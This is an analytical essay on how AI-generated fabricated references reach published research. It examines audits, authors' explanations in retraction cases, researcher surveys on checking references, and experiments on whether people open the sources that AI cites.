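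Review articles are harder to interpret. Topaz's team found a rate of fabrication 57 percent higher in reviews than in other articles, but that rate is per paper, not per reference. The average PubMed Central paper has about 51 references. If reviews average more than about 80, a reference in a review is less likely to be fabricated than one elsewhere, and review authors may be checking as carefully as everyone else. İlter's AI surveys averaged 186 references, though that is a different field.

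Topaz told 林 that fake references are harder to spot in a long list, and that researchers most often turn to AI to summarize a large literature. The second reason is plausible but not established. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) evaluates an arXiv policy on review papers and treats the belief that AI writes more of them as an assumption that needs testing.

The most direct evidence on AI use is that arXiv subfields with more estimated AI use also tend to have more fabricated references (r = 0.441). Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use by running 127,182 abstracts through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second detector and got 0.363. Squaring these correlations shows that estimated AI use accounts for 13 to 19 percent of the variation in fabricated references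 between subfields. The true relationship may be stronger, because an abstract is a poor guide to where the references came from. For example, a researcher may use a chatbot to polish the English but not to find citations.

This correlation is good evidence that many of the fake references come from AI, but it is almost no evidence of how well authors check their references. Fields that use AI more would have more fabricated references even if every author checked equally well. To compare how well people check, researchers would need papers whose authors took the same number of references from the same tools.

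### Why the rise came in mid-2024

Slow journals cannot be the main reason for the gap between ChatGPT's release and the steep rise in false references in mid-2024, because Zhao and colleagues found the same turning point on three preprint servers, which have no such delay. Topaz's team proposed that explanation. They also suggested changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes, but those would not have affected the preprint servers either. Growth in paper mills could have contributed to the rise in both journals and preprints. Topaz told 林 that the study had not established a cause, and that the possible causes reinforce one another, because journals that don't check references let in fakes from both chatbots and paper mills.

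In the formula, the AI search tools that Zhao and colleagues suspect would raise s and lower h. If search cut the share of AI-supplied references that are fabricated from 20 to 5 percent and checking didn't change, authors would have to take four times as many references from AI to keep the published rate where it was. That is possible if few authors had used chatbots for references before.

The conference audits put the rise somewhat later. Xu and colleagues saw no increase until 2025, and attribute it to AI agents that can write whole sections with little supervision. In computational linguistics, Sakai and colleagues found that the share of affected papers rose from 0.12 to 0.26 to 0.37 percent over the three conferences of 2024, then to 1.81 percent at the first conference of 2025. Authors submit months ahead, so they probably wrote most of those 2025 papers in the second half of 2024.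 This is closer to Zhao's date than to the arrival of agents in 2025, but the 2024 percentages are based on only 2, 7 and 11 papers.

Growing complacency could also explain the delay, because people need time to learn that a tool is usually right. It could even cause a more accurate tool to put more fabricated references into print. If the share of references that were fabricated fell from 20 to 10 percent, but the share of those fabrications that authors caught fell from 95 to 85 percent, the number published would rise by half.

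But less checking is unlikely to explain all of the twelvefold rise in Topaz's data. Even if authors had stopped checking altogether by the end of 2025, they would have to have caught about 92 percent of fabrications in 2023 to produce a rise that large, and more if the tools had improved in the meantime, as the tests suggest. Authors almost certainly took many more of their references from AI in 2025 than in 2023, which would have put more fakes into print even if they checked as carefully as before.

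## How authors explained the false references in their papers

Audits count false references but cannot show how each one got into a paper. In a few cases, authors have told a journal or a reporter what happened. Some had asked a chatbot to find sources, while others had only wanted it to format references or polish their prose. Unlike authors who ask for sources, those who ask for better grammar may not realize there are new references to check.

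### Finding and explaining sources

In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a September 2025 paper whose sole author was a high school student in Massachusetts. The paper argued that biased algorithms can worsen inequities in health care. According to Retraction Watch (2026), the journal investigated concerns that several references did not exist and found that the student had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified them before submitting. The student agreed to the retraction.

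In July, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted another paper for citing works that do not exist. Leiter (2026) reports in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* that an article in *Bioethics* had exposed the problem. The paper's author similarly said they had written the text themselves, used AI to understand the sources, and not adequately verified the references.

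Both authors said they had used AI to understand their sources, which may be why they did not notice that the sources were false. Before chatbots, someone who wanted to know what a paper contained had to find the paper or at least its abstract, and would have noticed if it did not exist. A chatbot can make up a reference and then explain it, so an author can feel familiar with a paper that does not exist.

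Both authors could have looked up each reference in a minute or two, and "complacency" is a fair word for not doing so. It is less clear why they didn't. The student was writing about the harm that flawed algorithms cause, so had probably heard that AI makes mistakes, but may never have learned what an author vouches for by citing a source. The retraction notice also mentions "evidence of peer review manipulation", which the publisher declined to explain, so careless referencing was not the paper's only problem.

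Authors sometimes describe their use of AI too vaguely to show what they asked it to do. In October 2025, *China Population and Development Studies* published a study of fertility in Hong Kong by a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong and Paul Yip, a professor there. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). Yip said that the student had used AI to assist with referencing and had failed to verify the citations, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*. That could mean the student asked AI to tidy a finished list or to provide sources, which would have given the student much more reason to check.

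Yip, the corresponding author, learned of the problem only when allegations circulated online. Checking five of the 61 references at random would have had about an 87 percent chance of finding a fake. But Yip apparently relied on a student rather than a machine, so "automation complacency" does not describe his part in it. The university found that the student had not declared using AI, according to The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references*. Co-authors who do not know a chatbot was involved have less reason to suspect the reference list.

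The journal at first defended the paper, then retracted it on December 15. Two days later, RTHK (2025) reported that the university had confirmed AI had invented the references and that Yip had stepped down as an associate dean. The student faced disciplinary proceedings.

### Formatting references the author already has

The clearest account of a formatting failure concerns a commentary on immune tissue in the aging brain, which two Israeli researchers published in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in September 2025. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the journal's editors noticed citations they could not verify. The researchers acknowledged that they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references appear in no public database. The researchers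 had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal's policy forbids. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on July 6, 2026.

A PubMed identifier is a number of up to eight digits that leads to one record in the database. It contains no information about the paper's title or authors, so a model that does not look it up can only guess. Even the models that Rao and Callison-Burch supplied with titles and first authors got only about half of the entries fully right.

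The authors presumably believed that Copilot would look up each number. PubMed's website does this reliably, with a button that produces a formatted reference from the record, and so do ordinary reference managers. After years of using such software, an author will reasonably assume that formatting a reference does not change which paper it refers to. That assumption comes from experience with programs that copy from a database, rather than with chatbots.

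Most of the references did not exist. Blaming Copilot would be a good excuse for one or two altered entries, but the authors had supposedly chosen these papers themselves, and reading the list once should have shown them that many entries were unfamiliar. If their account is accurate, complacency fits this case well, because they had the sources and little to compare, but apparently did not look.

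Braich declared a similar use of AI, with a different outcome, in *UK Supreme Court Ruling*, a commentary on transgender health care. Braich gave ChatGPT the titles, authors, DOIs and web pages, had it draft the reference list, then checked, corrected and completed every entry. This mostly means comparing two lists when the author has the original details. An author who supplies only identifiers has to open each record first, but that still takes only a few minutes for a dozen references.

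### Polishing and proofreading

Topaz, who led the PubMed Central audit, had less reason than any of these authors to expect a new reference. Topaz told 林 that the fake reference that prompted the audit came from a tool asked only to polish a commentary, and that it survived several rounds of checking. Polishing papers with AI had become routine by then, according to Fortune (2026). The journal queried the reference a few weeks after submission. "I felt deeply embarrassed," Topaz said.

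There are two likely ways for a fake reference to survive that much checking. The tool may have added it after the last check, in which case Topaz had correctly verified an earlier version of the paper. Or the fake may have already been there during the checks and looked right.

An author who asks for polishing expects changes to the sentences, so they reread those. Comparing the reference list with the previous draft would reveal an inserted reference in seconds, but only someone who already knew about the problem would think to do it. Topaz knew about it and checked, so complacency fits this case poorly. If there was a lapse, it was probably in when or how Topaz checked.

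AI revision can also damage references to real works. *The Fluoroscopy Paradox*, a review of radiation exposure in spinal surgery, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to draft and revise its whole text. Its authors declared that they had reviewed and verified everything the tool wrote. When the editorial team asked about the accuracy of the references, the authors compared each one with the original publication and found that AI-assisted drafting had introduced errors in author lists, page ranges and DOIs. Their earlier review had either not been detailed enough to catch the errors or come before the tool made some of the changes. They corrected the errors and explained in the published paper what had happened, which few authors do.

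In another case, the false references supposedly came from an attempt to check. In November 2025, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article criticizing PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published papers. Five of the article's 17 references appeared not to exist, and three more had wrong DOIs or links, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One reference credited an invented article to Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's cofounder. The DOI for an article attributed to the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis led to a study of bone death in rabbit hips.

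The last author, Mohammad Abdollahi, who is also the journal's editor-in-chief, said that two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, and that this had "caused issues". If so, they knew the references needed checking but gave the job to a tool that did worse than guessing in Xu and colleagues' test. This is a clear case of automation bias, and the authors may have believed that they had done the check.

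Abdollahi added that the journal's two programs for detecting plagiarism and AI-generated text had found nothing wrong with the article. Neither kind of program is designed to check whether a cited work exists. Readers on PubPeer soon found the false references, and six days after publication the journal added a note saying it was aware of concerns.

### How far to believe these accounts

Authors caught with false references have good reason to describe negligence instead of intent. Definitions of research misconduct usually require intent, and the author's institution decides whether misconduct occurred, as a source told Retraction Watch. Admitting to using a tool and forgetting to check its output is embarrassing, but admitting to making up a source can end a career. Blaming a formatting or polishing tool is even safer, because it implies that the author had read the real papers.

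An editor can easily test the claim that a tool garbled a reference list, because the author should be able to produce the original. The *PNAS* authors should have their PubMed identifiers, and the *DARU* authors should have an earlier draft. Many chatbots also save past conversations, so an editor could ask to see the author's request.

The bowel surgery article cited 12 nonexistent references. Its author told Retraction Watch (2026) that the wrong list had gone in by mistake and that a brain injury had contributed. But the first replacement list also contained nonexistent sources, and only the second contained real references. This casts doubt on the explanation, because if the author had simply attached the wrong file, the right one should already have existed.

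A peer reviewer named Ewart noticed that a paper on community radio cited a 2017 article under her name that she had never written. The journal rejected the paper, and another published it almost unchanged, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper rejected for AI, fake references published elsewhere with hardly anything changed* (2025). One author said that the team had used AI for "grammar and style only" and that some sources came from repositories whose holdings change over time. Changing holdings cannot explain a reference to an article Ewart never wrote. A polishing tool might have inserted it, as Topaz's did. But if the authors had seen Ewart's comments and left the reference in, the cause was no longer automation complacency.

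Some authors cannot explain the false references in their papers. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. At least nine of its 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. The journal's two editors and its deputy editor wrote the editorial and could not explain how the fake references got there, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

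The editors of *PLOS One* also received no explanation of how false references had entered a paper on producing a bacterial toxin in engineered *E. coli*, which they retracted in July 2026. Their notice, *Retraction* (2026), lists eight references that they could not retrieve and eight others that seemed irrelevant where the paper cited them. A reader who checked only whether the works existed would have missed about half of the serious problems in this paper. Unusually, the first author had asked to correct several references before learning of the journal's concerns, and later requested a retraction.

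Even candid accounts rarely explain why the author didn't check the references. The author might have trusted the tool because it had always been right, run out of time, or never been in the habit of checking. Only the first is complacency in the psychologists' sense. Topaz, the one author who did check, comes closest to describing trust built up through use, with the remark that polishing with AI had become routine.

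Cases like these come to light partly by luck. The article on bowel surgery came under suspicion after a clinician asked the hospital librarian, Jessica Waite, to find two of its sources. Even the people falsely credited may not notice. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, learned that a paper had cited a nonexistent work of hers only when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to apologize to her and five other scholars. Richardson told Retraction Watch that she suspects most such citations are never discovered (*Above and beyond*, 2026).

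Public cases also tend to be the flagrant ones. Most of the retracted papers described here had many false references, whereas most of the affected papers in Topaz's audit had only one or two. At the time of the audit, journals had corrected or retracted just 1.6 percent of the affected papers. An author with one fake reference among 40 therefore rarely has to explain it. Topaz's own fake was of this kind and is known only because Topaz chose to talk about it.

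## What researchers say about their own checking

Most authors who publish a false reference never have to explain it, so anonymous surveys are the main way to learn how ordinary authors check their work. In three surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share who said they always or nearly always check what an AI tool gives them was 87, 63 and 1 percent. The surveys reached different people and asked different questions.

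### How many researchers use AI for references

The largest surveys cover AI use in much more detail than checking. Wiley, an academic publisher, surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025. Its announcement, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, reports that 84 percent used AI, up from 57 percent in 2024, and that 62 percent used it for research and publication tasks, up from 45 percent. *Shaping the researcher of the future*, from the publisher Elsevier, reports that 58 percent of more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries used AI, up from 37 percent in early 2024. The difference between these totals suggests that the result depends heavily on who responds and what they count as using AI.

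In Wiley's survey, the share of researchers concerned about AI inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51 to 64 percent in a year, while use of AI also increased. Wiley thinks researchers became more cautious as they gained experience, which is the opposite of growing complacency. But researchers can worry about AI errors in general and still not open a particular reference to check it, and Wiley's announcement gives no figures on how often that happens.

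Eighty percent of Wiley's respondents used general tools such as ChatGPT, and only 25 percent used AI research assistants. According to IT Brief UK, 70 percent of the corporate researchers in Elsevier's survey said automatic citations and transparent sourcing would encourage them to use AI more. Transparent sourcing would make checking easier, though automatic citations can make it seem unnecessary.

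Smaller surveys asked about references. Linardon, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed 158 researchers in June 2025. Of the 110 who used AI for research, 27 used it to help format citations or references. In the survey that Xu and colleagues ran alongside their benchmark and audit, 40 of 75 AI users said they used AI for some citation task. The most common tasks were finding papers and formatting references, with 23 people each, and 15 people used AI to supply a citation where they needed one.

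### The GhostCite survey

Xu and colleagues emailed 300 randomly chosen authors and program committee members from the eight venues they had audited, and also posted the survey on social media. They received 97 responses and removed three for inconsistency. They don't report how many responses came from each source, so the email response rate is unknown. Students made up 64 of the remaining 94 respondents, and 14 people had never published a peer-reviewed paper.

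The best-known figure comes from asking AI users about a tool that "provides a perfect-looking reference", with the title, author, year and venue all seeming correct. Asked "do you still verify it externally?", 65 of the 75 AI users (86.7 percent) said they always did. Thirteen of the 75 (17.3 percent) said they had cited a paper suggested by an AI tool "without reading the full text of that paper". Of all 94 respondents, 39 (41.5 percent) said they had "copy-pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking its content".

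The table gives the full answers to these and three related questions.

| Subject of the question | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a perfect-looking AI reference | 75 AI users | Always 65, only if reading the full text 9, only if suspicious 1 |
| Citing an AI-suggested paper without reading the full text | 75 AI users | Never 62, once or twice 8, often 5 |
| Pasting BibTeX unchecked | 94 | Never 55, rarely 26, often 13 |
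| Verifying that a cited paper contains the claim | 84 | Every time 48, most of the time 20, only for critical claims 14, rarely 2 |
| Citing from the abstract or title when the full text is unavailable | 84 | Never 46, if necessary 35, often 3 |
| Checking the reference section as a reviewer | 30 reviewers | Carefully 7, skimming 18, no 5 |

### Is there a "verification gap"?

Xu and colleagues conclude that there is a "verification gap" between what researchers claim and what they do. Their main evidence is that 86.7 percent say they always verify AI references, but 41.5 percent paste BibTeX without checking it.

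The two figures are compatible. Of the 84 people who named their main source of reference details, 61 used Google Scholar's "Cite" button, 19 exported from publishers and 4 copied from other papers. An author might find every AI-suggested paper in Google Scholar and paste Scholar's BibTeX entry without reading the entry through. That author could truthfully say both that they always verify AI references and that they paste BibTeX unchecked. The totals imply that at least ten respondents gave both answers.

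Pasting this way can still copy errors into a reference list, such as the wrong title for the AugMix paper, and Google Scholar also lists some works that do not exist. But most of the resulting mistakes should be metadata errors in references to real papers.

The time frames also differ. "Always" describes a current habit, while "ever" covers a whole career, so someone who pasted one entry unchecked as a student counts among the 41.5 percent. Two-thirds of that group said they did it rarely, but people who repeat the figure tend to leave this out. In guidance for library users, Tay writes that the survey "exposed a verification gap" and gives 41.5 percent as the share who paste BibTeX without checking it, which makes the practice sound routine.

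Xu and colleagues removed three people who said they often pasted BibTeX unchecked but also strongly agreed that they meticulously verified every field of every entry. These answers were the clearest sign of a gap between what people said and what they did. Removing contradictory answers is a normal way to clean survey data, but these belong in the results of a study on whether people exaggerate their checking.

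Another figure in the argument, 44.4 percent, is for taking "no action" on suspicious references. It comes from a question about whether people report fake references in published papers, so it has little to do with whether they check their own references. Respondents could choose several answers, and 40 of the 48 "no action" choices were for verifying the reference privately without reporting it.

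Xu and colleagues also write in their discussion that researchers trust automated output and check it only superficially, for example by confirming that a title looks reasonable, but none of their 40 survey questions measured this. They did not examine any respondent's papers either, so the survey cannot show whether AI users cite more nonexistent works than other people do.

A better reason to doubt the 86.7 percent is that many of those who said they always verify were answering hypothetically. Of the 75 AI users, 35 said they did not use AI for any citation task, so at least 25 of the 65 who "always verify" must come from this group. Among the 40 who do use AI for citations, the share who say they always verify could be anywhere from 75 to 100 percent.

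Even those 35 may have references to check, because 74 of the 75 AI users had AI polish their writing, and Topaz got a false reference that way. An author in that position could honestly say they verify every reference an AI tool provides, without realizing that the tool had added one.

The audits don't show that the 86.7 percent is inflated, either, because plenty of fakes could reach print even if the survey answers were honest. Suppose that everyone who reported always verifying does so and catches every fake, that everyone else catches none, and that all authors take 20 percent of their references from a tool that invents a fifth of the references it supplies. Then about 0.53 percent of published references would be fabricated, somewhat above Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv.

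### Saying it exists and saying you read it

Xu and colleagues asked about verifying references externally. A respondent who only looked up each title in an index could accurately answer "always", so the question covers only whether respondents check that references exist.

They also asked how often respondents verify that a cited paper "actually contains the claim you are attributing to it" (a support check). Fifty-seven percent said every time, well below the 86.7 percent for AI references. A lower figure is expected, since a support check takes much longer. But the two questions went to different groups, and the question about claims covered all citations, including those found without AI.

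The 17.3 percent who had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading the full text may have read the abstract or the one section they needed. Xu and colleagues describe them as citing papers "without reading them", which is a stronger claim than the question supports. But the 17.3 percent is a share of all 75 respondents, including 35 who never use AI for citations. If all 13 who said they had done this are among the other 40, about a third of those who use AI for citations have cited one of its suggestions without reading it in full.

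Citing unread papers is apparently at least as common without AI. Forty-five percent of respondents said that if they could not get the full text of a paper, they would still cite it from the abstract or title, at least if necessary. Far fewer, 13 of 94, agreed that it is acceptable to cite a paper from an AI summary alone.

These admitted rates are well below some estimates from before chatbots. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper about software for checking manuscripts, cites Simkin and Roychowdhury as finding that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of citations without reading the original. But that estimate is based on misprints, which are mainly evidence that authors copied citations, not that they hadn't read the originals, so the comparison cannot show that today's respondents are hiding anything.

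### Surveys that ask about AI output in general

Linardon and colleagues asked AI users how often they took steps to verify AI output before using it in research. Of the 110 users, 69 said always, 33 said often, and one said never. The paper's summary combines the first two answers to report that "90%" verify outputs, but an author who "often" verifies may leave some references unchecked in every paper.

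The question was also about all kinds of output. The most common use was proofreading, reported by 80 of the 110. Verifying proofread text usually means rereading a paragraph, which an author would do anyway. Researchers who use AI to write or debug code can verify the result by running it. The answers therefore don't show whether the 27 people who used AI to format references compared the result with the original papers.

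Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Gap*, got very different answers from 373 medical students, doctors and faculty in Pakistan, recruited through social media in May 2026. Most (59.2 percent) chose the answer that they used AI mainly to save time and effort and "usually do not independently verify outputs before use". Only five people (1.3 percent) said they verified nearly all AI content before using it, and 118 said they verified selected outputs or references.

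Sajjad and colleagues use "verification gap" to mean the difference between how much people use AI and how much they check it. This differs from the gap Xu and colleagues describe, between what people claim and what they do. The Pakistani respondents mostly did not claim to check.

The wording probably made this easier to admit. The answer included a respectable reason, saving time, whereas Xu and colleagues practically warned respondents that a reference might be fake by asking about one that looks perfect. Linardon and colleagues' respondents had a different reason to sound careful. Their invitation said that a journal's executive committee was collecting answers to inform editorial policy, and many of those invited sat on editorial boards.

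The Pakistani survey described two imaginary situations involving references. In the first, AI text came with convincing references. 36.5 percent of respondents would assume the references were authentic, 27.6 percent would think them probably correct but check the important ones, and 35.1 percent said the references needed independent verification. In the second, one reference turned out to be fabricated. Of the respondents, 54.2 percent would delete it and keep using the rest of the output, while 26.5 percent would verify everything that remained. Trusting the rest is risky because false references often come in groups.

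Forty percent of respondents said they had never heard that AI may fabricate scientific information, yet 94 percent said they had personally come across AI information that proved incorrect or fabricated when someone checked it. At least 127 people, a third of the sample, must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. Perhaps they had seen ordinary mistakes and never thought of fabrication, but some may have chosen answers without reading them closely, so I would be cautious about the exact percentages. The sample is also unrepresentative, since 71 percent of respondents came from one province and 97 percent had already taken part in research.

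Daily users were about as likely as others to say they usually did not verify (60.4 percent against 57.4 percent, a difference well within chance). If complacency grows as people get used to a tool, daily users should check less. The result is weak evidence against complacency, because people who trust AI may choose to use it more, and frequent use does not mean the tool has usually been right.

Training in research methods made little difference to checking. Among trained respondents, 56.3 percent usually did not verify, compared with 62.1 percent of untrained respondents. The difference in disclosure was much larger, with about 52 percent of trained respondents and 17 percent of untrained ones saying they always disclosed AI use. Trained respondents may have learned the rule about disclosure without forming the habit of checking, or, because the figures are self-reported, they may have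 learned which answer about disclosure sounds right.

### Reviewers and responsibility

Thirty of Xu and colleagues' respondents answered questions about reviewing. When asked "do you explicitly check the Reference section?", seven said they checked it carefully, 18 said they skimmed it and five said no. The headline figure of 76.7 percent who do not check thoroughly includes both those who skimmed and those who said no. With only 30 people, sampling error alone puts the true share between 59 and 88 percent.

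Of the 30 reviewers who looked at references, 28 looked for missing related work, while only ten checked whether the cited papers existed. Twenty-four had clicked a DOI in a submission at least once to see if the paper was real, but only two did so frequently.

Of the 30 reviewers, 24 had never suspected a submission of containing fake references, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of excessive trust. Part of the reason may be that such references were rare. If one submission in 100 contained a fake, even a reviewer who caught every fake would have an 82 percent chance of finding none in 20 submissions. The rate in recent submissions is probably higher, but the question also covered reviews from before chatbots.

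Eighty-six of the 94 respondents held authors responsible for making sure references are genuine. Three chose reviewers, and the other five chose publishers or AI developers. Seventy thought peer review was ineffective or not very effective at catching errors in reference details, and 66 firmly supported automatic checks when authors submit papers.

Asking which author is responsible for checking the references would have been useful. Paul Yip and his doctoral student could both have answered "authors" while each expected the other to check. Five co-authors may all accept responsibility in principle without any of them opening the references.

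### Why "I always check" can be wrong

Social-desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Almost every researcher knows they are supposed to check references, so this bias should make checking look more common than it is. Survey results probably also depend on who responds, because people who care about references are more likely to finish a survey about them.

Researchers admit more when they are anonymous. In Bienz and colleagues' audit of four conferences, no paper acknowledged using AI to generate citations, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use and 13 papers contained false references. AI probably generated citations in at least one of those 13, though perhaps not in all. In Linardon and colleagues' anonymous survey, 68 percent of AI users admitted that they had not disclosed their use of it in research. Most of them thought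 that disclosure was unnecessary or that their use was too minor to mention, so this was easy to admit. Admitting to unread or unchecked references may be harder.

Anonymity doesn't correct the answers of people who sincerely believe they checked. Topaz told 林 about checking every citation and still missing the fake, and could have honestly answered "always". A participant in Silverchair's *Five things researcher interviews taught us about AI and trust* said that when researchers search for a suspicious reference, the AI summary at the top of the results may wrongly confirm that it exists. Someone who stops there has looked it up externally, as Xu and colleagues' question requires, without learning whether it is real.

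### Better questions

Asking about the last paper someone submitted would avoid much of the vagueness of "always" and "ever". A survey could ask respondents to open that paper, pick three references at random, and report what they did with each before submitting, with choices such as nothing, looked it up, read the abstract, read the relevant passage, or read the whole paper. This would separate checking that a source exists from checking that it supports the claim. People may also find it easier to admit skipping one reference than to call themselves careless.

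A list experiment gives more protection to people who are embarrassed. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I attended a conference this year", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My last paper cites a work I never looked up". Nobody says which statements are true. The estimated share for whom the sensitive statement is true is

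share = average count with five statements − average count with four.

If the averages were 2.3 and 2.0, the estimate would be 30 percent. Because each respondent's count also includes harmless statements, it doesn't reveal that the sensitive one is true of them unless all five are.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If each is true of half the respondents, independently of the others, a survey the size of Xu and colleagues' would have a margin of error of more than 40 percentage points. With Wiley's 2,430 respondents, it would be about 8 points. A list experiment also cannot correct for false memories, since someone who wrongly believes they looked up every reference will leave the sensitive statement out of their count.

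Researchers could test respondents' answers by looking up the references in their papers, but respondents would have to agree to name those papers and give up their anonymity. The test would also need many more people, because at the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, three references from each of 94 respondents would include only about one fake.

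## Experiments and usage data on whether people check AI's sources

Google users open a source cited in an AI summary about once in every 100 times they see a summary, and users of an AI research tool open a cited paper from roughly one report in 20. Both figures come from records of what people did, so they avoid the main weakness of surveys. But almost none of the behavioral evidence comes from researchers writing papers. The research tool's logs come closest. The participants in the other studies were members of the public, students and doctors, and the doctors were judging diagnoses, not references.

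### How often people open a cited source

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results that links to sources. People clicked on one of those sources in about 1 percent of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in another 8 percent, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without an Overview. They stopped browsing after 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16 percent for pages without one.

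The 1 percent figure is approximate. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each Overview, and they collected the Overviews in April 2025, after the browsing they studied, so some may have changed. More importantly, many searches, such as how long to boil an egg, do not call for checking, and accepting the summary in those cases is not complacency.

Researchers looking for literature have more reason to open the sources. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs of 258,935 queries from February to August 2025 to Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. One of Asta's tools, ScholarQA, answers a question with a report. Each citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper and a link to its page on the search engine Semantic Scholar. Users followed at least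 one of these links from 5.5 percent of the reports that a language model had rated high quality, and from 3.8 percent of those it had rated low quality.

These rates probably understate how much users checked. The cards show excerpts, so users can partly check whether a source supports a claim without leaving the report, although the tool chooses the excerpts. Users may also have looked papers up elsewhere, which the logs would not record. Users also take little risk by not checking that a reference exists, because tools that search before answering rarely invent references. Haddad and colleagues treat clicks as a sign of satisfaction, which would explain why better reports received more of them.

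The logs do not record which citations ended up in a paper, but some users were clearly looking for something to cite. One had a sentence about malnutrition that already credited "WHO, 2023" and asked for help finding the source.

### What a citation does to trust

A citation might reassure readers so much that they feel no need to open it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 paid online participants. Each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The team randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations were given random links from other people's questions. Participants could see a link's web address by hovering over the citation.

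Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and a single citation produced most of it. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8 percent). Even this figure overstates checking, since a hover reveals only an address and may be accidental. Of the people shown five citations, 58 percent hovered at least once, compared with 25 percent of those shown one, but five citations also take up more space, which makes accidental hovers more likely.

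The paper's regression doesn't clearly show that random citations raised trust, although its abstract says they did. Valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones only about 0.13, which is probably within the margin of error. A clear effect from random citations would have been striking evidence that people respond to the mere look of a reference.

The gap in ratings between answers with valid and random citations is puzzling. Participants could tell the two apart only by hovering over the citations, which they did for a tenth of the answers. Those answers would have had to lose nearly three points each to produce the whole gap, but the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Perhaps the people who received random citations happened to be less trusting from the start. The regression treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes a chance difference like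 this look more significant than it is.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 US adults rate answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People who saw AI answers with clickable references trusted them more than people who saw the same answers without references. Replacing a reference with a broken or invented one made no detectable difference to trust.

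One would expect this if few people opened the references. However, Li and Aral replaced only one reference per answer, so someone who opened a different one would have found nothing wrong. They also left two of the nine answers unaltered because Google's references for them were already hallucinated. Participants had little reason to check the references because they received a fixed fee, and half of them finished the whole experiment in about 11 minutes.

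Participants who saw references spent longer on each answer and clicked more than those who saw none. But participants who reported more trust in the AI answers spent less time on them, as the complacency account predicts. The link with trust is only a correlation, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways from those who do not.

### Students who had to check

Students in two chemistry courses at the University of Michigan wrote essays with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own chatbot. As part of the assignment, they were told to check every reference the chatbot proposed. A library lecture warned them that chatbots invent references and showed them how to verify one.

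University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* reports that 47 percent of 456 chatbot-generated references had at least one fabricated element, typically a year, issue or volume. The figure therefore includes many metadata errors, and it measures how accurate the references are rather than whether people check them. Sevryugina and Vargas (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI Generated Sources in Scientific Literature*, separated errors about real works from fabricated references in what seems to be an earlier count from the same project. Of 483 references, 262 were correct, 96 described a real work wrongly, and 125 (26 percent) were fabricated.

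Fabricated references remained in the final version of 49 percent of the students' reports. That figure counts reports, not references, so it doesn't show what share of the fabrications students missed. Suppose each draft had ten references and 26 percent of all references were fabricated. If nobody had checked anything, about 95 percent of the final reports would have contained at least one fake. If all students checked equally well, they would have had to remove about three-quarters of the fakes to lower that to 49 percent. Alternatively, half of them may have removed every fake while the other half removed almost none. The University of Michigan Library gives neither the number of students nor the number of references per report, so both remain possible.

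Many students handed in false references after a warning, a lesson and an explicit instruction. The chatbots were wrong about half the time, so too much trust in a usually reliable machine is a poor explanation. Several students complained that none of the references they received existed. The library suggests time pressure, overconfidence or disengagement as causes. Students reported that verifying references and reworking the AI's text often took more than an hour.

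### Whether people check a reliable tool less

The complacency account predicts that people will check a tool less as it proves more reliable. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiment, people missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. Testing the prediction for references would require varying how often a tool invents them and counting how many references people look up. No experiment seems to have done both.

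*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes experiments in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. These experiments are the nearest attempt to measure whether people check what an AI tells them, but they recorded whether people's final answers were correct, and a person can give a wrong answer after checking or a right one without checking.

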